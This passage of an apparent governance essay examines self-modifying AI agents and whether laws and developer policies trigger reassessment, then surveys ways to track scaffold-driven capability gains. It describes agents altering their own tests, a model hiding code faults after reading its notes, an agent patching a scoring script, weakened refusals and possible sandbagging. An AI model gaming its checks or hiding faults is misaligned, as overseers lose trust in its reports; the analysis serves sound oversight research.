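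California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also uses a compute threshold. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

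The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but requires these large developers to explain in a published framework how they decide. A developer could choose to count a major change to its scaffold. Even then, the duty arises only when the developer deploys something, and the developer deploys nothing when an agent adds a file to a customer's computer. SB 53 covers more when developers use their own models. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and a self-built scaffold could contribute to that risk.

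### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most capable models, was drafted on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. An opening recital limits the chapter to models "and not AI systems", but under the same recital, assessors should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the other software a model may be built into and the computing power available when it runs.

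Other parts of the text also do not clearly separate the model from the system. The glossary treats a model with access to different tools as a different version. A list of possible sources of risk includes the capability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". The last of these describes the billing agent's three edits fairly well.

A company that has signed the code must repeat its full risk assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. The code's examples of such grounds include access to additional tools and a material change in how AI systems use the model. A tool that an agent writes for itself literally counts as an additional tool, but the code is about large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model,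 and a script that sets a clock to UTC affects none of them.

If thousands of agents were instead writing tools that made them much better at breaking into computers, that could well undermine the developer's case. The code would then require a new assessment within a reasonable time after the developer learned of the problem. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have stayed the same, or another exemption applies.

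The code also requires developers to monitor their models after release, including within any of their own AI systems that run on those models. This would cover a coding agent that a developer sells, presumably including what happens when the agent's memory fills up. OpenClaw is a harder case because other people wrote the scaffold and users run it on their own machines.

### High-risk systems that keep learning

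The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether somebody should get credit. These rules cover the whole system, so they apply to its notes, tools and control code.

The provider of such a system has to check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into use. The provider must repeat this check after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first check and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

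Billing software isn't on the Act's high-risk list, but software that ranks job applicants is. Suppose an agent doing that job saves a note after two months that people with gaps in their careers rarely get hired, and starts to place them lower. The note would probably disadvantage women, who are more likely to have taken time out to look after children. If the provider hadn't foreseen this and the system no longer met the Act's requirements, the system would need a new check because of the note.

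A provider might try to avoid this by writing in the documentation that the agent will keep notes on what makes applicants successful. Read loosely, that sentence exempts every note the agent writes. A stricter reading is that the provider has determined only the mechanism that writes the notes, $U$ in the notation of Ren and colleagues, and not the changes $U$ later makes. The strict reading seems better because the Act's recitals say that the provider must have assessed the changes as well as determined them, and a provider can't assess notes that the agent hasn't written yet.

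The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events that could point to a substantial modification, and to limit feedback loops in which biased output shapes later input. The hiring note is one such loop. But none of these duties applies yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

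### What the developers' own policies cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 came out in July and was still the latest version Anthropic listed in December. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report on all publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

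In each case, a model triggers the extra analysis. The 2024 version came closer to covering scaffolds, because it also called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a phrase broad enough to include better tools and prompts. Version 3.4 has dropped that trigger. The change may matter little, since the regular reports now come at least as often and Anthropic could discuss self-built scaffolds in any of them, though whether to do so is largely its own choice. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research institute, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

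OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is phrased more in terms of deployments. It applies to new frontier models, agentic systems that substantially raise capability, and significant changes in how an existing model is deployed. One of its most serious thresholds describes what a "tool-augmented model" could do to well-defended computer systems, so it applies to a model and scaffold together. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August the company used the framework to conclude that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

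The framework could well require an assessment if OpenAI released a powerful new memory feature, but it much less clearly requires another when a customer's agent fills that memory.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another for any later version of the model that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It also says testers should give the model suitable scaffolding, so that they assess the kinds of system people are likely to build with it.

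| Rule or policy | What it covers | What triggers a fresh assessment | Would a self-written note or tool trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Models that another firm has modified | Nothing directly; the firm takes on a provider's duties above a third of the original training compute | No, because it uses no training compute |
| EU Code of Practice | The most capable models, in their foreseeable surroundings | Grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Only if it matters to a large-scale risk and the developer learns of it |
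| AI Act, high-risk rules | Whole systems in listed uses and products | A substantial modification | Possibly, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| SB 53 | Models trained with over $10^{26}$ operations | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | No, unless it matters to the developer's own internal use |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's models | Three to six months passing, or a more capable or riskier model | No, though the next regular report could discuss it |
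| OpenAI's framework | Models, agentic systems and how OpenAI deploys them | A large gain in capability or a significant change in deployment | Unlikely, though releasing the feature behind it might |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google's frontier models | A new model, or a version with meaningful new capabilities | Unlikely |

### Who would notice the change

Judging by the table, nobody has to reassess the deployed billing agent after it changes itself, and the same is true of nearly every other agent outside the high-risk uses. Even where a rule could apply, the duty usually falls on somebody who is badly placed to notice the change.

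The billing company can open the notes folder at any time but isn't required to. Although the model's developer has duties, it has no particular reason to look at this customer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the note reaches them with every session, but only as a few lines of text among millions of requests, which the developer may have promised customers not to keep. If the company runs an open model on its own machines, the developer sees none of this.

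Rules can't reasonably require a test after every edit. The code of practice suggests 20 business days for most evaluations of a large-scale risk. The Discord agents in Agents of Chaos each edited their text files about 11 times a day, so each would make roughly 300 edits during a four-week evaluation.

Assessing the mechanism is more practical. Giving an agent the ability to keep notes is one identifiable change, and several of these texts could require the developer to assess it. Under the European Commission's code, testers should match the expected conditions of use, with equivalent scaffolding and tools. An agent in ordinary use has a memory full of its own notes, so there is a good argument that testers should fill the memory before they start. The code doesn't say this explicitly, and a developer could plausibly claim to have complied after testing with an empty memory.

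### What checks on the weights can show

Suppose that somebody had a perfect method for inspecting weights, one that revealed every tendency training had left in them. Its result would be some function of the weights alone, $I(\theta)$. Since the billing agent's weights never change,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t \;\Rightarrow\; I(\theta_{t+1}) = I(\theta_t)$$

and the inspection gives the same answer before session one as it does after session three. It could tell the company that this model tends to trust its notes, which would be well worth knowing. It couldn't reveal that a note exists. Reading the model's internal activity while it works is different, because that activity depends on the text in the context window, but somebody would have to do this on the running agent.

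Securing the weights has a similar limit: it doesn't protect the billing agent's notes, which are in an ordinary folder. The code of practice asks developers to keep a register of every stored copy of unreleased weights, encrypt them, and restrict which people and programs can reach them. Plans Anthropic published in 2024 include requiring several people to authorize access and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

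These protections still help anyone investigating the agent. If the company knows the weights are the same as last month, a lasting change in behaviour must have come from somewhere else, and the files are the obvious place to look. This only works if the company has fixed the model version it uses, since developers also update models.

California's definition of a critical safety incident also focuses on weights. It includes unauthorized modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but has no matching item for tampering with an agent's files. Harm from such tampering could still qualify under another heading, such as loss of control of a model.

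### Whether strong tests limit what later edits can add

Testing before release is the most promising of the three checks, because testers can choose the scaffold. Suppose they try a model in the best scaffolds they can build and it still can't carry out a serious cyberattack. A defender of current practice can argue that an agent's homemade notes and scripts are unlikely to do better. If $S$ is the model's score on some dangerous task, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of scaffolds the testers tried and $m$ is a safety margin, the claim is that at every later time $t$

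$$S(\theta,\Sigma_t) \;\le\; \max_{\Sigma\in\mathcal{T}} S(\theta,\Sigma) + m$$

The code of practice more or less accounts for this by calling for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what relevant attackers could manage, and for a margin that allows for later gains in capability. Evidence that self-written skills often added little or did harm also supports the argument.

But the inequality holds only if the testers searched at least as well as everyone who comes after them, including the agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, does not assume this. OpenAI treats a one-time capability test as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds keep improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains in the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold show how low such a bound can be when the first scaffold is crude.

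An agent in use can also learn things that no tester knew. This may not matter much for biological weapons, since a billing agent is unlikely to come across the missing steps in its work. It matters more for cyberattacks, because months of notes about one company's network, including which machines are out of date, could help an agent break into that network even if its general skill hadn't improved.

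The tests also depend on the model doing its best. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities and recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the inequality covers only what an agent can do. Notes can also change what it tends to do, as they did when Sonnet 5 began to hide faults in code. To bound that change, testers would need to know the model's worst conduct across all the scaffolds it might write. A search for the highest-scoring scaffold may miss it, because the most damaging notes may not be the ones that help most with the task.

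Developers often test dangerous capabilities on a version of the model without its usual refusals, which partly addresses the problem. If that version can't help with a weapon, it matters little whether the agent's notes later weaken its refusals. But once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer's case for releasing it depends on refusals and other safeguards, so weakening them matters a great deal. Under the code, assessors are asked to consider how likely safeguards are to become less effective, which gives them a reason to test refusals with a memory that has built up through use.

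So the argument from strong tests is fairly convincing for dangerous knowledge that an agent won't meet in its job. It is weaker for hacking, and it doesn't cover conduct.

### Whether readable files make up for this

The defender also argues that files are easier to inspect than weights. This is true, and it's an advantage of agents that keep their lessons in text.

It assumes, though, that somebody looks in all the right places, which may include the company's own code. They may also look too late. The European Commission's code of practice warns that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of it, so it asks developers to keep records beforehand. Claude Code is a small example of how records get lost, since it deletes old transcripts but not notes.

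Whoever reads the notes also has to recognize a bad one. If the owner of the billing company opened the folder, she would find a short, clear note that a careful employee might have written, with no malicious instruction in it. To see the problem, she would have to know that some of her customers are in other time zones and think to check their invoices.

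## How capability gained this way could be tracked

A company has five main ways to check whether its agent can do more than it could last month. It can keep a history of the agent's edits, repeat its capability tests, remove the scaffold the agent built, undo one part at a time, or require each rewrite to pass a test before the agent may keep it. Researchers have tried versions of all five, mostly on benchmarks.

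### Version history and approval

The company puts the agent's instructions, memory store, tools and control code under version control. Each edit then leaves a record of what changed, when and in which session, and ideally of which model wrote it and why. A person can also approve edits before they take effect.

*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps unusually good records. The system improves agents that repair security flaws by having a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, edit the scaffold of a weaker, frozen model. The weaker model doesn't edit its own scaffold, but the same records would suit an agent that does. A ledger lists every set of proposed edits with the reasons for it, its test results and whether the system accepted it. In one entry, Opus noticed that Gemma-4-31B did better when it wrote comments inside its commands. Runs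 with at least two such comments early on succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. Opus then required a comment before every command, and the success rate on separate tasks rose by 32.5 percentage points.

Somebody who read only the finished instructions might mistake a rule about comments for a matter of style. It is also easy to assume that a rule matters when it has no effect. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, examined an agent that had gone through seven successful rewrites. Its code included a rule for avoiding solutions that had scored well by luck. They replayed the rule over later runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. They could not tell which parts of the code produced the agent's gains and which were leftovers.

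Readable files don't guarantee predictable behaviour, because the same text can affect different models differently. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a weaker model used a recipe from its scaffold in 30.8% of runs, while a stronger model used the same recipe in 94.2%. Tallam similarly argues that a reviewer can see what an agent has stored in memory without knowing how strongly it will influence later decisions.

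Keeping a history of the edits is easy, but reading it takes a lot of time. At the rate of the Discord agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a thousand agents would make about 11,000 edits a day, and reading them at one minute each would take more than 180 hours. A company could require approval only for changes to tools or control code and for edits that affect many tasks. *Always-On Agents* suggests recording, for each stored item, where it came from, which users and tasks may draw on it, what authorizes it to influence an action, and whether anyone can undo its effects. Those records would help a reviewer decide what to read first.

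Few systems keep such records. *Always-On Agents* coded 435 works and found much more research on saving and retrieving information than on governing or undoing it. Li found that benchmarks often report an agent's final score but not how its skill library changed.

### Repeating tests on the deployed pair

A version history shows what the agent edited but not what it can now do. To find that out, testers copy the deployed model and its scaffolding, including the full memory, and run the copy on a fixed set of tasks. This detects a gain whatever its cause, including one from a file the history doesn't cover.

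Every attempt has to start from the same copy, and testers have to discard whatever the agent writes during an attempt. Otherwise the second attempt could use notes from the first. Dong and colleagues give each memory-free run a new workspace and memory area, share no history or cache between runs, and never feed the results back to the agent. Testers of a deployed pair need most of the same rules, but they should start each run with the agent's real notes.

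Rules and policies on frontier models rarely call for a new test when an agent edits its own scaffold, so the company would have to set its own schedule. It could test whenever the agent adds a tool or edits its control code, and once a month to catch the slower effect of accumulating notes.

The main cost is the number of tasks needed to detect a modest change. If an agent solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the difference between two separate tests has a standard error of about

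$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose an agent is tested on 100 tasks before it changes its scaffolding, memory or tools, and on 100 different tasks afterward. If its success rate is near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the error to 2.5 points takes 800 tasks in each test. Using the same tasks both times also reduces the error, but agents' results still vary between attempts at the same task.

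A more serious problem is that an overall score can hide large changes in opposite directions. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, divide a change in score into recoveries and regressions:

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

Here $p_0$ is the original success rate, $r$ is the share of former failures that now succeed, and $q$ is the share of former successes that now fail. The researchers tried several automatic methods of improving scaffolds on one model, then tested the results on DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 coding tasks. The model solved 73.2% of them in its original scaffold. With a scaffold from Self-Harness, recoveries added 13.3 points and regressions subtracted 13.0, for a net gain of 0.3. Some of those results would have changed even with the same scaffold, because runs vary. But a company that looked only at the total would have missed any real change in which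 tasks the agent could do. For dangerous capabilities the recoveries matter most, because losing the ability to attack one kind of system doesn't offset the danger of learning to attack another.

The choice of test tasks also matters. Meta-Harness improved the same model on the tasks used to develop the scaffold, but the model's score on DeepSWE fell by 4.1 points. If an agent edits its scaffold in response to the test tasks, a rising score may show only that the agent has adapted to the test.

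Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest also measuring coverage, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. An agent that goes from solving a task twice in five attempts to solving it every time has become more reliable, but its coverage at $k=5$ hasn't changed. A rise in coverage is better evidence that the agent can do something new.

### Removing the scaffold and giving it to another model

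Testers can find out where a gain lies by scoring the model with and without its self-built scaffold, and then giving that scaffold to a second model. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| | Original scaffold | Scaffold built by model A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Model B | 38% | 52% | 14 points |

Removing the scaffold takes A from 55% back to 40%, so 15 points depend on the files. That alone doesn't show whether the files would be any use without A's particular weights. Model B provides the answer, because it gains nearly as much from files it had no part in writing:

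$$\frac{52-38}{55-40} = \frac{14}{15} \approx 0.93$$

About 93% of the gain transferred with the scaffold. The remaining point may reflect a better fit with A's weights, but on a few hundred tasks it could just as well be chance. The two models' scores differ by only 2 or 3 points in the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold changes either model's score by about 15.

This places most of the gain in the scaffold, but it doesn't prove that the files contain new knowledge. A better editing tool might have let both models use the same ability they already had. To tell whether the scaffold adds knowledge or only elicits existing ability, testers would still have to compare scaffolds written before and after the agent had tried the tasks.

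Other results for model B would mean something different:

| Model B goes from 38% to | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 40% | The scaffold suits A in particular, perhaps by correcting A's habits |
| 30% | The scaffold interferes with how B works |
| 70% | B had more unused ability than A, and the original scaffold was holding it back |

If A still scored 55% after the removal, the testers would have missed something, such as comments the agent had left in the company's code or an update to the model.

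Real transplants have produced several of these patterns. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, a scaffold developed with a weaker Qwen model raised that model's score from 29.2% to 78.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. By the calculation above, only 19% of the gain transferred to Gemini. But Gemini had much less room to improve, so it is fairer to compare the share of failures the scaffold eliminated, which was 69% for Qwen and 59% for Gemini.

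*TTHE* (2026) gave two models a scaffold that had evolved with a DeepSeek model on a batch of database questions. MiMo V2.5's score rose from 32% to 56% and GPT-5.5's from 36% to 68%. The test reused the questions the scaffold had evolved on, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

Lbath and colleagues found that a scaffold built for one model doesn't necessarily help another, and that each model gains most from its own. This is because models fail in different ways, as their two Gemma models did. In the basic scaffold, 45% of the larger model's runs ended before it had submitted a repair, usually because it kept repeating commands. The smaller model tended to give up early, after a median of 16 steps. A guard that interrupts loops helps the larger model but does little for the smaller one.

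A model's high score in a scaffold developed with another model doesn't by itself show how much the scaffold helped. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 96.89% of the Polyglot coding benchmark in a scaffold that had evolved around a smaller Qwen model. To work out the scaffold's contribution, one also needs DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in the original scaffold.

A regulator who asks how much self-modification added could reasonably get different answers depending on which scaffold is used as the baseline. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), models rewrote the scaffolds they were running in. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, scaffolds by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 5 points higher than a simple starting scaffold, but about the same as the products people normally use with those models.

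Removal tests can also show what improved. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that a small model's average score rose by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of attempts in which it delivered any plan rose from 59% to 88%. On tasks where it delivered a plan with both scaffolds, its score rose by only 0.011 to 0.022. Most of the gain came from the model finishing more often, and there was little sign that its plans had improved.

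Testers can move a scaffold to different work as well as to a different model. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) moved evolved scaffolds between programming languages and found a gain in 18 of 20 combinations. Between 20% and 40% of each scaffold dealt with one language's tools.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as testers try to separate more causes. Dong and colleagues plan to vary access to skills (three settings), memory (two), the scaffold product (four) and the model (eleven). Testing every combination three times on only four tasks takes 3,168 runs.

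### Shared tools and whose capability a test measures

The smaller Gemma model repaired 4.8% of the flaws in one benchmark with the basic scaffold and 40.8% with the scaffold that Opus 5.5 had built for it. The second figure is a fair measure of what Gemma can do when deployed with that scaffold. It provides little evidence about whether Gemma can improve itself, because a much stronger model diagnosed its failures and wrote its tools.

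Shared skill libraries make capability gains harder to trace. Li describes SkillClaw, a system that revises shared skills using the experience of many OpenClaw users. When testers remove such a library, they remove the work of many agents, perhaps running on different models. An agent can also improve without editing anything, because another user's agent changed a skill they both load. A company that retests only after its own agent makes an edit would miss that improvement.

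If the system records each file's author, testers can score the agent with only its own files, with only the shared ones, and with both. This works less well once agents start merging tools. If a tool combines code from three models, testers can't cleanly remove one model's contribution, so it makes sense to attribute the capability to the agent and the shared library together.

### Rolling back one part

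A rollback test restores one part of the scaffold to an earlier version, leaves the rest unchanged and measures how much of the changed behaviour remains. It is modelled on Tallam's experiment, in which about two-thirds of the shift remained after the agent's self-description was restored. A better version would add a control missing from that experiment, an agent with the same memories whose self-description never changed.

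The test detects dependence between parts, which a removal test misses because it removes everything at once. As with the ratchet problem, restoring only the billing agent's original start-up instructions may change little while the note and the clock tool remain. If the owner deletes only the tool, the instructions still require it, and the agent may write it again. If the owner deletes only the note, the instructions and the tool remain. The date test may keep passing in each case, and a careless tester could conclude that none of the three edits mattered.

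The method's main weakness is that when parts back each other up, each looks unimportant if tested alone. Testing every combination would reveal this, but three edits have only eight combinations, while twenty have more than a million. In practice, testers would have to restore related edits together, using the version history to identify them.

They also need a system that can restore its parts. *Always-On Agents* calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the stages it surveys. The paper proposes a test protocol that puts an agent through a series of events and then inspects its stored state. The score depends on both the agent's answers and whether changes and recoveries took effect. An agent that promises to forget a permission would fail if the permission were still in its files.

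Tallam argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is still changing. For the billing agent, that means reviewing its memory store often, as well as its instructions.

### Hidden tests before the agent keeps a rewrite

The other methods are used to check for a change after it has happened. A company can instead apply each rewrite to a separate copy of the agent, test that copy on tasks the agent hasn't seen, and discard the rewrite if the copy fails.

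AIDE², a system by Srikanth and colleagues, rewrites an agent that carries out machine-learning research. Each rewritten agent sees one score while it works on a set of tasks. The system uses a second score, hidden from the agent, to decide whether the new version replaces the current one. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years.

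The agents being rewritten could not see the private scores on the hidden test, but the agent that proposed the rewrites could, so it had many chances over 99 rounds to adapt to them. One of its edits also affected the test itself. A scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault and did not exploit it, but a tester would still want to keep the scoring code where the agent can't edit it.

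Chance is another problem. If a test wrongly passes a useless rewrite with probability $\alpha$, the probability that at least one of $N$ independent useless rewrites gets through is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 20 rewrites, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. A bad version that passes then becomes the starting point for later ones. Lbath and colleagues reduce this risk by retesting any promising candidate on fresh runs. Their system rejected the proposals in 17 of 22 rounds. Five proposals for the smaller Gemma model would have lowered its success rate by more than 30 points.

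The success rate alone did not always reveal a faulty tool. One proposal raised it by 15 points even though the tool it added failed in 590 of its 611 calls. A separate check on new tools caught the fault, and the repaired version contributed to the largest gain for that model.

Each version needs its own test, because versions can differ widely in performance. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of saved skills for embodied agents, found that independent rewrites in a single campaign succeeded on from 4 to 44 of 45 hidden layouts.

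A test of performance may also miss changes in conduct. In AIDE², conduct happened to improve. Agents less often produced code that did well on an isolated speed test without a matching benefit in real use. The share of such cases fell from 55% to 32% on 38 test cases outside the selection tasks. But the workflow that Shao and colleagues studied scored better on coding while refusing far fewer malicious requests. A hidden test should therefore include requests the agent ought to refuse.

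### Auditing new tools

An audit inspects the rewrite itself as well as its results. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* with agents that write their own safety tools. When their system, EVOLVE, meets a new risk, it writes a small program to detect that risk, or merges the new code with an existing tool. It runs the resulting tool in an isolated environment, and a language model then checks the tool for ten common types of security weakness. Tools that fail go back for repair.

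With two of the models tested, an average of more than 20% of the new tools had a weakness, even though the tools were meant for safety. Auditing cut the share of risky tools from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for finance tasks with GPT-4o.

These figures are good evidence that new tools should be checked, but the audit is not very independent. The same underlying model writes and audits the tools, under different instructions, and Yang and colleagues also used a language model to count the weaknesses. A flaw that such models tend to overlook could therefore be missed at every stage. The audit also looks for insecure code, so the billing agent's clock tool, which is secure, would probably pass.

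### Scoring edits before they run

Testing every proposed edit takes a lot of compute, so Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to predict which edits would help. Their formula combines the success rate of the agent being edited with eight numbers that summarize the text of the edit. At each step it ranks eight proposals, and only the top one is tested.

The predictions correlated only weakly with measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. They still helped in some cases. With GPT-4o on one coding benchmark, the final agent solved 87.0% of new tasks, compared with 84.2% when the formula ignored the text of the edit. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 86.6% and 85.3%, a difference that could be chance.

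To make its forecast, each run first had to measure 96 sample edits, which used between 66% and 72% of all its evaluations. The formula also predicts task success, not safety, so a high score doesn't justify skipping the test. It is better suited to deciding which edits to examine first when there are too many to examine at once.

### Where each of the four views would start

Someone who counts the scaffold as part of the agent would start with repeated tests of the deployed model and scaffold together. Someone who counts only the weights would start with removal and transplant tests, which separate the model from its scaffold. Someone who thinks self-modification comes in degrees would start with rollback tests, because the share of a change that survives rollback is one measure of how large the modification was.

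The niche view gives the best reason to begin with hidden tests. An agent can alter its surroundings, including its own tests, and the billing agent has already altered one of those tests. A test that the agent can't access maintains the pressure that its clock tool removed.

All four would need the version history, because testers have to know which files to copy, remove or restore. The billing company might need only that history and one hidden test, which would check an invoice for a New York customer on a computer whose clock the agent can't set.
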